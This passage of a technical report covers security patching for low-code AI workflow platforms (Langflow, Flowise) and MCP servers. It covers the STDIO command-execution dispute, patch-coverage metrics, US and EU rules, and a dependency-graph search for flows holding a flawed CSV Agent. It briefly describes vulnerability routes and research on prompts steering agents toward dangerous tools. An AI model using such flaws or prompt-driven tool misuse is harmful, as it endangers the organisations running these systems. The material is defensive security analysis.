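The two-thirds figure is uncertain because the program may have reported many false matches. It scored about 5 billion pairs and reported 1.06 million matches. If it wrongly matched just one unrelated pair in 10,000, it would produce about 500,000 false matches. The main test set had only 150 unrelated pairs, too few to reveal such a low error rate. A safer minimum is the 14.6% of skills that were exact duplicates of others, which doesn't depend on the program's scoring.

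A copy of a flawed skill doesn't always contain the flaw. Zhu and colleagues found 938 skills containing code patterns associated with security weaknesses, though some were probably harmless, since skills for security testers contain attack code on purpose. The program linked the 938 skills to 6,376 related ones, but the related skill contained the same pattern in only 16% of the links. The team also found 22 skills carrying malware from a known campaign, and most of the skills closely related to these contained the legitimate instructions without the malware. An administrator can use similarity to decide which skills to inspect, but still has to check each one for the flaw.

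Sometimes there is no original left to check for a fix. *SkillsBench* (2026) counted about 2 million listed skills, but only 767,430 (38%) could be downloaded from their source repositories. Some of the other repositories were private or deleted, and some listings had no downloadable source.

### The dispute over MCP's STDIO transport

Everyone agreed that the SQLite and Postgres servers' code had a flaw, but in April 2026 Anthropic and the security company OX Security disagreed about whether MCP's shared libraries had one.

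The dispute concerns STDIO (standard input and output), one of the ways an application can communicate with an MCP server. The application runs a command to start the server as a program on its own computer, then exchanges text with it. Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to add MCP to their products, pass this command to the operating system without checking that it starts an MCP server.

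This is safe if the developer writes the command into the product, but dangerous if the product accepts it from someone the owner has no reason to trust. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that Langflow let anyone add STDIO servers through its settings without logging in. OX found 915 Langflow servers reachable from the internet.

#### The case for a fix at the root

OX suggested that Anthropic change the SDKs to run only commands that developers had listed in advance, unless the developers set a flag, `allow_unsafe_command_execution`. Anthropic had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation but still maintained the SDKs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026) reports that OX had raised the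 issue repeatedly since November 2025.

OX's researchers told ITPro that "developers are not security engineers" and argued that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to discover the problem (*AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*). OX had made more than 30 disclosures to different projects, which suggests that developers often get this wrong. For example, Letta and DocsGPT, two platforms for building AI assistants, did not offer STDIO servers in their web interfaces but still accepted them in requests sent directly to the server. A default restriction might well have protected both.

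#### The case for leaving it to developers

Anthropic called the behaviour expected and said developers were responsible for checking the input. In the statement that ITPro printed, it said the user has to approve the "file change". Relying on approval makes sense for a coding assistant that edits settings on its user's own computer, but it doesn't address web platforms where a stranger supplies the command. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO.

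*If "stdio" is a Vulnerability, So Is "git clone"* (Hirschberg, 2026) makes a fuller case against OX's description of the problem. Hirschberg, chief technology officer of another security company, ARMO, points out that many developer tools, including npm, Jupyter and VS Code, run commands from settings files. Git runs scripts from a particular folder by design, and the vulnerability arises when an outsider can put a script there. By the same reasoning, he places the flaws in the products that let outsiders choose MCP commands, and he accepts that those flaws were real. He also warns that AI agents can now edit settings files that tool designers expected a person to review.

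Anthropic is right that the platform can distinguish a developer's command from a stranger's and the SDK can't. Restricting commands is also difficult. Flowise already allowed only certain programs, but OX bypassed the restriction by using permitted programs to run other commands. OX cited this as evidence for a fix in the SDKs, but a list of permitted programs there would have the same weakness unless it also restricted the arguments passed to each program.

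The proposed flag resembles LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code`, which Langflow's CSV Agent turned on for every user. A platform that lets users add their own MCP servers might also turn on OX's flag for everyone. The flag still seems worth adding, because the platform's developers would have had to make that choice deliberately, and products that never needed arbitrary commands would have had a safer default. But each product would still have needed the new SDK, and some pin the old version, so the flag would not have protected every product "instantly", contrary to OX's claim.

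#### What OX's figures measure

The 150 million figure in OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* is the total number of downloads of the affected packages from PyPI and npm, according to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, an unsigned blog post. Automated systems inflate that total, as they do for the Postgres server. It also includes downloads by developers who wrote a fixed command into their product, which is the safe way to use STDIO.

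According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, OX found 7,000 servers on public internet addresses with STDIO active and extrapolated to 200,000. That means about 28 unseen servers for each one it found, and OX didn't explain the ratio in its announcement. Having STDIO active also doesn't necessarily let a stranger choose the command, so the 200,000 is at best a rough upper estimate. OX's strongest evidence is that it ran commands on six live platforms.

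#### Separate fixes for each product

The SDKs stayed the same, so each project's maintainers had to decide what to do. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists the results, although some projects may have released fixes since.

| Project | What happened | What remains for its users |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Maintainers fixed it in version 1.83.7 | Upgrade |
| Upsonic | Maintainers added a warning in version 0.72.0 | Control who can supply commands |
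| Letta | The company fixed its hosted service; the advisory still lists all versions as affected | Protect any server they run themselves |
| Langflow | The advisory lists all versions as affected, with no CVE number | Restrict access and watch for a separate notice |
| LangChain's MCP adapter | Maintainers treated the behaviour as expected | Check commands in their own products |

An administrator who runs several of these products has to follow each one's notices, and the notices can be wrong. OX's announcement lists CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz, two unrelated AI products, while its advisory lists CVE-2026-30616 for Jaaz. A Jaaz administrator who searched for CVE-2026-33224 could find Bisheng's patch and conclude that Jaaz had one too.

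## What ordinary patch management counts and what it misses

If the firm's administrator upgrades Langflow the day the CSV Agent fix comes out, the security team's records will show no vulnerable servers and someone will close the ticket. But HR's flow will still run its January code, because Langflow by default keeps using the copy stored in the flow. Everyone will have followed the usual procedure, but organisations designed it for servers and packages, not saved flows.

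### The standard patch cycle

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes patch management in Special Publication 800-40. Its fourth revision, Souppaya and Scarfone's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022), covers everything from laptops to factory equipment. The cycle can be condensed to the following five steps.

1. Inventory: the organisation keeps an up-to-date list of its computing assets and the software on each one, down to individual packages and libraries.
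2. Match: staff follow notices of new flaws and compare the affected versions with the list.
3. Prioritise: they decide how urgent the flaw is and whether to patch it or respond in another way, such as turning off a feature or isolating the machine.
4. Install: they test the patch, often on a few machines first, and then install it on the rest.
5. Verify: they confirm that the patch has taken effect, and keep checking that nobody has undone it.

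Ordinary patch management works well for a flaw in the Langflow server itself. The inventory lists the machines that run Langflow, the advisory lists the affected versions, and an administrator installs a fixed one. When the flaw is in a component, administrators follow the same steps, and no one notices the flows that use it.

### The CSV Agent in the cycle

On the firm's main server, an inventory tool would find the operating system, Python, Langflow 1.7.3 and LangChain, but not the six CSV Agents. The agents are part of flows, which Langflow stores as records in its database, and a tool that lists packages doesn't open that database. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend using any inventory functions that a platform already has, so an organisation could get a list of flows from Langflow, but someone has to think of doing this and set it up.

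Matching has the same limit because advisories identify software by package. GitLab's database files *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), an entry for another Langflow flaw, under the PyPI package `langflow`. Scanners automate this matching. Tenable's *Flowise < 3.1.0 の複数の脆弱性* (2026), the Japanese page for a scanner check that covers several Flowise flaws, lists the check type as "Version Based". That suits Flowise because its component code comes with the server, but the same type of check on Langflow would report the CSV Agent flaw as gone once the server reached 1.8.0.

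Souppaya and Scarfone advise organisations to let scanners log in to each machine, since an outside scan misses a lot. For user-built AI workflows, logging in wouldn't help unless the scanner also looked inside the saved flows.

The security team rates the server when it sets priorities. The guide recommends that organisations approach patching asset by asset and record each asset's importance, network connections and main users. All six flows therefore share one rating, even if strangers can use one and only two people in Finance can use another. After the upgrade, the server and its flows leave the queue.

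The installation ticket goes to the server's administrator, who can upgrade Langflow but probably can't tell whether HR's flow still gives sensible answers with a new CSV Agent. The HR manager could tell, but never sees the ticket. The guide allows for this kind of split by asking organisations to record who administers each asset, and its examples include end users and shared responsibility. A company that treated flows as assets could record each flow's owner in the same way.

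Verification should catch the mistake. Souppaya and Scarfone ask for confirmation that a patch has "taken effect", and they note that some patches don't take effect until applications are redeployed or settings are changed. By that standard, the firm hasn't finished patching. But whoever checks the upgrade will probably look at the version number, see 1.8.0 and consider the upgrade complete.

A server that has passed its check can also end up running unpatched code again later. The guide warns that restoring a backup may bring back unpatched software, and on Langflow a database backup contains the flows and their stored code. An employee who imports an old exported flow brings back old code too, but only for that flow.

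On a generous reading, the NIST guide already recommends most of what flows need, but the records and tools that organisations use to follow it cover only packages.

#### A wrong version number

Version numbers can also mislead when the flaw is in the platform. On 17 March 2026, Langflow's maintainers disclosed CVE-2026-33017, which let a stranger run their own code on the server by sending it a flow containing that code. The release notes for version 1.8.2 mentioned a fix, and NVD and GitHub's advisory database listed 1.8.2 as safe. But the maintainers' own advisory gave the fixed version as 1.9.0, which they hadn't released yet.

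In *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), researchers at the security company JFrog, settled the contradiction by trying the attack. They did not find the fix among the changes in version 1.8.2, and they successfully ran a public exploit against both the PyPI package and the official Docker image. The maintainers quickly corrected the advisory.

Version 1.9.0 came out on 14 April, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), four weeks after the disclosure. A company that had moved every server to 1.8.2 in late March could have reported complete success while every server was still vulnerable.

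### Patch coverage

Patch coverage counts flow deployments instead of servers: the ones that run the fixed code, divided by all the affected ones.

Suppose a company has 10 Langflow servers on default settings. Its staff have built 120 flows with the old CSV Agent, each with one deployment. The administrators upgrade all 10 servers, and the owners update and redeploy 30 of the flows. The server team reports that 100% of servers are patched, but patch coverage is 25% because the other 90 flows still use the old CSV Agent.

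Even 25% may overstate how well protected the company is, because one old flow that an attacker can reach puts its whole server at risk. The number of servers with no affected flows left therefore also matters, and it depends on which servers received the 30 updates.

| What the company counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Servers upgraded | 10 ÷ 10 | 100% |
| Patch coverage | 30 ÷ 120 | 25% |
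| Servers with no affected flows left, if owners updated three flows on each | 0 ÷ 10 | 0% |
| Servers with no affected flows left, if owners updated every flow on two servers and six elsewhere | 2 ÷ 10 | 20% |

The total number of affected flows is harder to get right than the number updated. If a later search finds 80 more affected flows that nobody has updated, coverage falls from 25% (30 ÷ 120) to 15% (30 ÷ 200), although the company is no less safe. An early figure is likely to be too high, because the flows missing from the list are mostly ones that nobody has updated.

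Deleting flows raises the figure. If owners delete 20 old flows, the company has 30 fixed deployments out of 100, or 30%. That is a real improvement, but the company should report deletions separately from updates, or a manager may think owners are updating faster than they are.

Blocking custom components would stop the old code from running in all 120 flows at once, but some flows would probably fail. A failed flow is safe from this flaw but hasn't been successfully updated, so the report also needs a separate line for failed flows.

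Souppaya and Scarfone are wary of single percentages because having 10% of assets unpatched could mean serious trouble or sensible priorities, depending on which assets they are. They suggest grouping results by the importance of the asset and of the flaw, then reporting each group's share patched by the deadline and its mean and median time to patch. A company could group its flows in the same way.

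Patch times can also mislead. Suppose the 30 updated flows took a median of five days. Reporting five days as the median time to patch would make patching look fast, but it would leave out the 90 flows still waiting. The median for all 120 can't be calculated yet, because fewer than half of them have been updated.

### How quickly organisations patch

Patching is slow even where the standard cycle fits. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites Verizon's annual data breach report, which found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. Tenable sells tools for finding and prioritising flaws, so it has a reason to stress the delay, but CISA cites the same figures.

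*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the public code of 52 open-source language models. Only 30 of the repositories had a file listing the packages the model needs. Of the models with such a file, 75.8% listed at least one package version with a known vulnerability.

The researchers also looked for accepted pull requests (proposed code changes that the maintainers had approved) that dealt with vulnerabilities, and found them in only nine of the 52 models (17.3%). Where maintainers did update a package, half of the updates came within 11 days of a clean version's release. Like the five-day median above, this figure leaves out cases where maintainers never updated the package.

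A flawed package in one of these files isn't always dangerous, since the model's code may never use the flawed part. Liu and colleagues also studied packages, whose maintainers can at least get automatic notice of new versions. Nobody seems to have published patch coverage for saved flows. It is probably no better than for packages, because many flow owners don't write software and no advisory is addressed to them.

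#### The 12,000 Flowise servers

Flowise's maintainers fixed CVE-2025-59528, a flaw in the platform rated 10 out of 10, in version 3.0.6 in September 2025. The security company VulnCheck saw the first attacks more than six months later and counted between 12,000 and 15,000 Flowise servers on the public internet. SecurityWeek's *Critical Flowise Vulnerability in Attacker Crosshairs* notes that it was unclear how many of them ran a vulnerable version. The widely quoted server count includes patched servers, so it doesn't measure how many still needed the fix.

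An attacker also needed an API token, a password that programs use, so even an unpatched server wasn't necessarily open to everyone. The flaw was in the server's own code for handling MCP connection settings, so upgrading to 3.0.6 would have protected old flows as well as new ones.

### Attacks on Langflow in 2026

Flowise's administrators had half a year before the first known attacks, but Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that attackers were using that Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure. No exploit code was public at the time, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours* explains that the attackers worked from the description in the advisory. Twenty hours is far shorter than the median repair time of 43 days, and Langflow's administrators had no working stable release to install anyway.

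This was one of many Langflow flaws that attackers have exploited. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, a review by VulnCheck researchers Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, found evidence that attackers had used only one Langflow flaw before 2026. By mid-August 2026 the researchers had added 11 more. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks on another, CVE-2026-0768, on 1 September, and eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) described exploitation attempts in October.

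Many organisations use CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) to decide what to patch first, but it included only six of the 12 flaws on VulnCheck's list. Two of those six were added late, one about four months and the other about five months after VulnCheck had recorded them as exploited. An administrator who waited for CISA to list a flaw would have patched those two late and would have had no prompt from the catalogue to patch the six it left out.

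VulnCheck also put real, vulnerable Langflow servers online as decoys and recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks using three of the flaws. The total measures attacker activity, since the victims were VulnCheck's own machines. VulnCheck set up one decoy on 12 May with Langflow 1.6.9 and automatic login. An intruder had control of it eight days later and went on to steal its credentials. On another decoy, the attacker got in through a flaw that VulnCheck had listed as exploited a year earlier, and later used the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

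Attackers can still exploit old flaws because outdated servers remain online. VulnCheck could still see hundreds of vulnerable Langflow hosts. In the second half of August, when the current Langflow release was 1.11.5, CrowdSec recorded 275 internet addresses trying to exploit a flaw that the maintainers had fixed in version 1.7.1.

#### Most of these flaws are in the platform

The CSV Agent flaw is not among the 12 on VulnCheck's list. Most of those 12 seem to be in the platform, in the parts that handle logins, uploaded files or code sent to the server. Upgrading Langflow fixes these platform flaws without anyone having to open a flow. When attackers began using CVE-2026-9198, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* correctly told administrators of versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 to update immediately.

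The same was true of two critical flaws that IBM announced in late October. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that they affected every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. IBM had no workaround, so the only remedy was to upgrade to version 1.13.0. An administrator with one free afternoon should spend it upgrading the server and leave the flows for the next day. The upgrade also supplies the fixed components that owners need for their flows.

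Still, the CSV Agent's absence from the list is only weak evidence that attackers ignore component flaws. An attack on the platform often involves a strange request to a particular address, which a monitoring tool can recognise, while one through the CSV Agent may look like normal use. To attract such an attack, a decoy server would also need a working flow containing the CSV Agent, and VulnCheck doesn't mention adding one.

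Upgrading isn't always enough for a platform flaw either. The flaw CrowdSec was tracking can expose the secret key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. An attacker who copied the key before the upgrade could presumably keep forging logins afterwards, so CrowdSec advises administrators to upgrade and then replace the key. A count of upgraded servers would miss the key replacement, just as it misses the flows.

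### Who has to patch

In the United States, the strictest general deadlines apply to federal civilian agencies, which must follow Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued by CISA on 10 June 2026. CISA (2026) recommends the approach to other organisations but can't require it. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that the directive doesn't apply directly to federal contractors, but agencies must review their contracts, which may impose the same duties on contractors.

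The deadline for each flaw depends on four yes-or-no questions. The agency has to work out whether outsiders can reach the affected asset. For each CVE, CISA publishes the answers to the other three: whether the flaw is in its catalogue, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives them total control. Tenable lists the resulting deadlines.

| Situation | Deadline |
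|---|---|
| In the catalogue, and gives total control | Three days, plus a check for signs that attackers have already got in |
| Some other high-risk combinations, such as an exposed asset with an automatable flaw that gives total control | Three days |
| Most other flaws in the catalogue, and several high-risk ones outside it | 14 days |
| Lower-risk combinations | 60 days |
| None of the four risk factors | The next scheduled system upgrade |

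Agencies have 180 days from the directive's release, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting all of these deadlines. CISA tried the system at one large agency, where about 1% of the vulnerabilities it found fell into the three-day groups and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Some three-day deadlines fell before that December date. Forkast reports that CISA added CVE-2026-9198 to its catalogue on 4 August and gave agencies until 7 August to fix it.

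The CSV Agent flaw would probably have a three-day patching deadline on a publicly reachable server. It wasn't among the six Langflow flaws in the catalogue, but CISA lists the attack as automatable, and a successful attacker can take over the server.

The directive is less clear about what an agency would have to do in those three days. It assigns deadlines to assets, and agencies must identify and tag the ones that outsiders can reach at an internet address, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog from the law firm Covington. A flow normally shares its server's address, so the agency would tag the server. An agency that upgraded Langflow and recorded the CVE as fixed would probably look compliant, even if its flows still ran the old code. A stricter reading is possible, since the agency has to fix the vulnerability and the old code would still contain it.

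The longest deadline, which lets the agency wait for the next upgrade, is reasonable when the upgrade contains the fix and puts it into use. But for a low-risk flaw in a Langflow component, the agency could wait months, install the upgrade, and close the case while every old flow still runs the flawed code.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, mainly concerns companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU, not the organisations that use them. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to provide security updates throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years. They must also draw up a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the product's parts that covers at least its top-level dependencies. These duties start on 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are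 actively exploiting, and they must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about them.

The Act has lighter requirements for open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so IBM's duties for Langflow depend partly on how it offers the product. A bill of materials for Langflow would list the packages in the product but couldn't include flows that customers build later.

The firm with the seven flows isn't selling them, so the Act doesn't require it to update them, though data-protection law may still require it to keep HR's records secure. If the firm sold its spreadsheet assistant to other companies as part of a product, it would probably count as a manufacturer and be responsible for fixing the old CSV Agent.

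## Finding every flow that depends on the component

To fix the CSV Agent everywhere, an administrator first needs a list of the flows that depend on it. Searching the server's saved flows for "CSV Agent" is a good start, but it misses copies on other servers and flows that use the component through another flow. A dependency graph, which is a set of records joined by one-way links, can cover both. A program can follow the links from a flawed component to everything the flaw affects.

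n8n has a scan for vulnerable workflows, but neither n8n nor Langflow seems to keep the whole graph described below. A company would probably have to build its own flow registry, which could be an ordinary database.

### Records and links

The registry holds records for packages, component versions, flows, deployments and owners. Each link points from an item to something it depends on or came from, and there are three kinds:

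- "Contains" links a flow to a component in it, a component to a package that its code imports, or a deployment to the flow it runs.
- "Calls" links a flow to another flow that it runs, including one that an agent can use as a tool.
- "Was copied from" links a duplicated or imported flow to its original. It also links a deployment to its flow if the deployment runs a separate copy.

A flow can use the same component twice, with different code or settings each time, so it needs a separate "contains" link for each instance.

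| Record or link | Fields |
|---|---|
| Package | Name; version; servers where it is installed |
| Component version | Current name and any earlier names; version; hash of the source code; package that supplies it |
| Flow | ID; name; server; owner; dates of the last edit and last scan |
| Deployment | Flow; server and address; date it went into service; hashes of its code, if it has its own copy; whether the server runs stored code |
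| Owner | Person or team; contact details; deputy |
| "Contains" link to a component | Flow; instance ID; component; hash of the stored code; settings that affect security |
| "Calls" link | Calling flow; called flow or its address; whether the call is fixed or an agent decides |
| "Was copied from" link | Copy; original; date; method, such as export or duplication |

A script can identify which version of the component a Langflow flow contains by hashing the component's code and looking up the hash in the history that Langflow's maintainers keep. The script should hash only that code, because the flow file changes whenever someone moves a box on the canvas. On n8n, the code is on the server, so the script can use the component's name and version number instead of a hash.

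### Collecting the data from Langflow

Langflow's `lfx upgrade` command can supply many of the "contains" links. It reads an exported flow and prints the name, class, ID and status of each component instance. By default, it leaves the file unchanged. An administrator can export flows one project at a time and run the command on each file, but would need a separate script to add the hashes.

The command's status labels, like the update notices in the editor, describe compatibility, not security. An instance with a dangerous flaw can be labeled "SAFE". "OK" means that the code matches the index supplied with that release of LFX, so a release from before the fix would label the flawed CSV Agent "OK". "BLOCKED" means that the installation doesn't have the component, perhaps because nobody installed its bundle.

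Component names can also change. When Langflow's maintainers began moving components into separate packages in version 1.10, they gave those components longer identifiers. For example, `DuckDuckGoSearchComponent` became `ext:duckduckgo:DuckDuckGoSearchComponent@official`. Langflow updates the name in a saved flow only when someone opens the flow, so a search has to look for both names. A flow that nobody has opened for a year still has the old name and is also especially likely to contain old code.

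"Calls" links take more work to collect. A flow that runs another flow usually has that flow's name or ID somewhere in its settings. If it makes the call over the web, it may have only an address, which the script has to match to a deployment. "Was copied from" links are easiest to record at the time of copying, because the original server has no record of where people later import an exported file.

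### The search

The search starts at the flawed component and follows the links backwards, from each item to whatever depends on it.

```
start = every version of the component that has the flaw,
        plus any version that nobody recognises
found = start
queue = start

while queue is not empty:
    item = remove the first record from queue
    for each link that points to item:
        source = the record where the link begins
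        if source is not in found:
            add source to found
            add source to queue

return the flows and deployments in found
```

Checking each flow against `found` ensures that the search processes it only once, even if several routes lead to it. The check also prevents an endless loop when two flows call each other. The search stops when the queue is empty.

If the registry has an index of links by destination, the search takes time proportional to V + E, where V is the number of records and E is the number of links. Suppose a company has 10,000 flows with 10 component instances each, plus 20,000 "calls" and "was copied from" links. An ordinary computer can check all 120,000 links in well under a second. Without the index, the program might have to reread every link for each flow, which is 1.2 billion checks. Most of the work is in collecting the data and keeping it current.

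The work each flow needs depends on its type of link. On a platform that runs stored code, someone has to edit every flow that directly contains the flawed component. A flow that only calls an affected flow needs retesting after the affected flow changes. If the search found a flow only through a "was copied from" link, someone should first check whether it still contains the flawed component, because its owner may have removed or repaired it since the copy was made.

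### An example with eight flows

Suppose a company's main server runs seven flows, A to G, with stored code. A, B, C and D contain the flawed component. E and F call B, and G is an agent that uses F as a tool. The owner of A exported it to a colleague, and the copy, A2, is on another server.

| Step | The search follows links back from | New flows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The component | A, B, C, D |
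| 2 | A, B, C, D | E and F, which call B |
| 3 | E, F | G, which can use F |
| 4 | G | None, so the search stops |

The search finds seven flows on the main server and misses A2. If someone had recorded the export, the administrator could have followed the "was copied from" link from A to A2. Without that record, the administrator has to scan the other server, which will find A2 because it contains the component itself.

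Flows A, B, C, D and A2 need editing. E, F and G contain no flawed code, but they need a retest because fixing B could break them. For example, if the component is the CSV Agent, the new B may stop answering until its owner changes a setting, and E and F would then get an error.

If each of the eight flows has one deployment, deploying a fixed B raises patch coverage from zero to 50%, because E, F and G then use the fixed code too. Once the owners update A, B, C and D, the main server's report will show 7/7, or 100%. Actual coverage will be 7/8, or 87.5%, because A2 still has the flaw.

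#### If F holds a copy of B

If F's owner pasted B's components into F instead of calling B, F has its own copy of the flawed code, and updating B doesn't change that copy.

| | F calls B | F holds a copy of B |
|---|---|---|
| Flows to edit | A, B, C, D, A2 | A, B, C, D, F, A2 |
| Flows that need only a retest | E, F, G | E, G |
| Flows that use fixed code after an update to B alone | B, E, F, G | B, E |
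| Patch coverage after updates to A, B, C and D | 7/8 (87.5%) | 5/8 (62.5%) |

The search finds the same flows in both cases, so the total wouldn't reveal a mistake in the registry. If the registry wrongly listed F as calling B, F's owner would get a request to retest F after the update to B. The test would pass because nothing in F had changed, and F would go on running the flawed code. A scan of F's contents would catch this, so the registry should get its "contains" links from the saved flows and not from owners' memories.

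### What the search misses

#### Tools that an agent chooses at run time

If agent G's saved settings list its tools, a scanner can add a "calls" link from G to each one. A link means only that G could call the tool, and it may never do so. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes the same approach to mapping agents written in Python. The program includes every call that the code allows, because nobody can predict which tool a language model will choose.

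This doesn't work if the list of tools isn't in the flow. G might connect to an MCP server and fetch the current list of tools at the start of each run. Someone could add F to that server tomorrow, and nothing in G's saved flow would change. Wang and colleagues' program, which looks for agents in which a prompt could influence a dangerous tool, has trouble with this too. When the researchers checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no warnings, they found nine risks the program had missed, and tools attached while the program runs were among the main causes.

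The registry can also hold records for MCP servers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) suggests recording a server's name, version, code hash, permissions, signature and last audit date. For this search, the record also needs a dated list of the tools the server offers, which a scanner has to refresh regularly. The list would only show what the server offered when it was scanned.

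#### Edited copies

Changing a single character in a component's code changes its hash. If HR edits how its CSV Agent handles dates, the hash no longer matches any release, but the dangerous line is still in the code. Searching only for the hashes of flawed releases would miss HR's flow.

Using hashes to rule instances out is safer. If the stored code matches a fixed release, the instance doesn't need new code, although its owner may have turned the dangerous setting back on. If the code matches a flawed release, the instance needs fixing. If the code matches neither, someone has to read it or run a more specific check.

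For the CSV Agent, a script could search all stored code for `allow_dangerous_code` and show a person each match. This would also find a copy that someone had renamed "Budget helper". Many flaws have no such distinctive text, but a similarity measure like the ones Kim and colleagues used on MCP servers could at least list the most likely copies first.

#### Flows outside the registry

Flows can also be on laptops, in backups, in code repositories and on servers that a department set up without telling anyone. Someone may be running an exported flow with LFX alone, so a complete list of the company's Langflow servers could still miss a flow in daily use. Other programs can depend on a flow too, such as a web page that sends customers' questions to B.

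The administrator of the second server, by contrast, will find A2 but not A, because the search follows links backwards and the copy link points from A2 to A. Anyone who finds an affected copy should therefore also tell the owner of the original.

A search can't list flows that nobody has scanned, but its report can include what was scanned. CycloneDX, a widely used format for bills of materials, lets authors mark a list as complete, incomplete or unknown, and specify whether the missing parts are the company's own or someone else's. "Seven flows on the main server; second server not scanned" is more useful than "seven flows" because the reader then knows where to look for flows the search missed.

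### What run logs add

Run logs can reveal dependencies that aren't in any saved flow. If G's log shows that it used F, the administrator can add a "calls" link even though G's settings list only an MCP server. The main server's log may also show requests to B from an unfamiliar program, along with the access key it used. The key's owner can probably identify the program.

When logs show a flow calling the component, that is a good reason to add a link between them. A flow's absence from the logs is a poor reason to remove an existing link, because a 30-day log will usually have no trace of a flow that Finance runs once a quarter.

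For this purpose, a log entry should include the flow, deployment, caller, any tools used, and the hash of the code that ran. With the hash, an administrator could tell whether the server used the stored code or its own copy, instead of inferring this from the server's settings.

The text an agent reads and writes is not a sufficient record of what a flaw did. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (Ji, Wei et al., 2026) tested 52 known flaws in open-source software by running agents on inputs chosen to trigger them. In 51 cases the flaw had an effect, such as an unauthorized file read. The model received evidence of the effect in 32 of these cases. In another 15, the tool's result contained evidence, but the program running the agent removed or lost it before it reached the model. In the other four, the tool's result contained no evidence.

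A log of only what the model saw would therefore have missed 19 of the 51 effects (37%). The researchers triggered the flaws on purpose, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in normal use. Their analysis tool, OSCAR, starts from a flaw and a component that someone has already identified, so it can't replace the search for affected flows.

### Research systems that map agents

Ji and colleagues cite two earlier systems that draw graphs similar to the one above, Agent-BOM and Wang and colleagues' AgentFlow, but neither was designed for saved flows.

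*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Agent-BOM, which combines a bill of materials with a record of what an agent did. One layer lists lasting parts such as models, prompts, tools, code and long-term memory. The other records each run, including the agent's goals, decisions and actions. An investigator can trace a suspicious action back to its source and forward to its effects.

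Agent-BOM has no record type for a flow or a component instance, so an administrator would have to adapt it. If every flow is treated as an agent, G could "delegate" to F, F could delegate to B, and B could depend on a code record for its copy of the component. Treating F as one of G's tools wouldn't work, because the format's tool records have no outgoing dependency links, and the trail from G would end at F. Even with flows treated as agents, A2 would look unrelated to A, because the format has no link for "was copied from".

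The researchers' software builds the graph from live runs in OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. They tested it on four attack scenarios, where the aim was to explain what had already happened. In a patch search, the graph would omit any affected flow that nobody has run since the software was installed.

AgentFlow reads an agent's source code without running it. Wang and colleagues tested it on 100 projects and got results for 98, finding 2,295 components and 1,008 links between agents and their parts. One of the tools they compared it with listed 3,615 items, mostly models and software packages, but no links. An administrator with that longer list could tell that the company had a flawed component, but not which agents used it.

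AgentFlow supports five programming frameworks for agents and explicitly excludes agents built on low-code platforms such as Dify, so it would need a new front end to read Langflow's files. This front end should be easier to write than the existing ones because a saved flow already lists its components and their connections, which AgentFlow currently has to work out from Python code. AgentFlow would also have to combine the graphs of separate flows to find that G depends on B.

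### Recording flows in a bill of materials

CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for bills of materials, can both record a component instance inside a flow, but neither was designed for it. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* has a component type for low-code platforms, but none for flows or agents. An administrator could list the HR flow as an application and put each component instance inside it. In this example, the hash is shortened and the property name is made up:

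```
{
  "type": "application",
  "bom-ref": "flow-hr",
  "name": "HR spreadsheet assistant",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "library",
      "bom-ref": "flow-hr/csv-agent-1",
      "name": "CSV Agent",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "8c1f..."}],
      "properties": [
        {"name": "example:allow_dangerous_code", "value": "true"}
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

Each `bom-ref` must be unique, so two CSV Agents in the same flow would have separate entries. CycloneDX's list of dependencies can record that E calls B, and its "pedigree" field can record that A2 came from A. A flow doesn't belong in the standard's "workflows" section, which describes how someone built or deployed a piece of software.

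SPDX can describe a saved flow as a file and the stored code as a snippet of that file. Version 3.0 already has the relationships `contains`, `invokedBy` and `copiedTo`, which fit the three kinds of link, although `invokedBy` and `copiedTo` point in the opposite direction. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next version increases the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. In January, SPDX (2026) released a first candidate of version 3.1 for testing and warned that some features might change.

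#### Getting scanners to find the flaw

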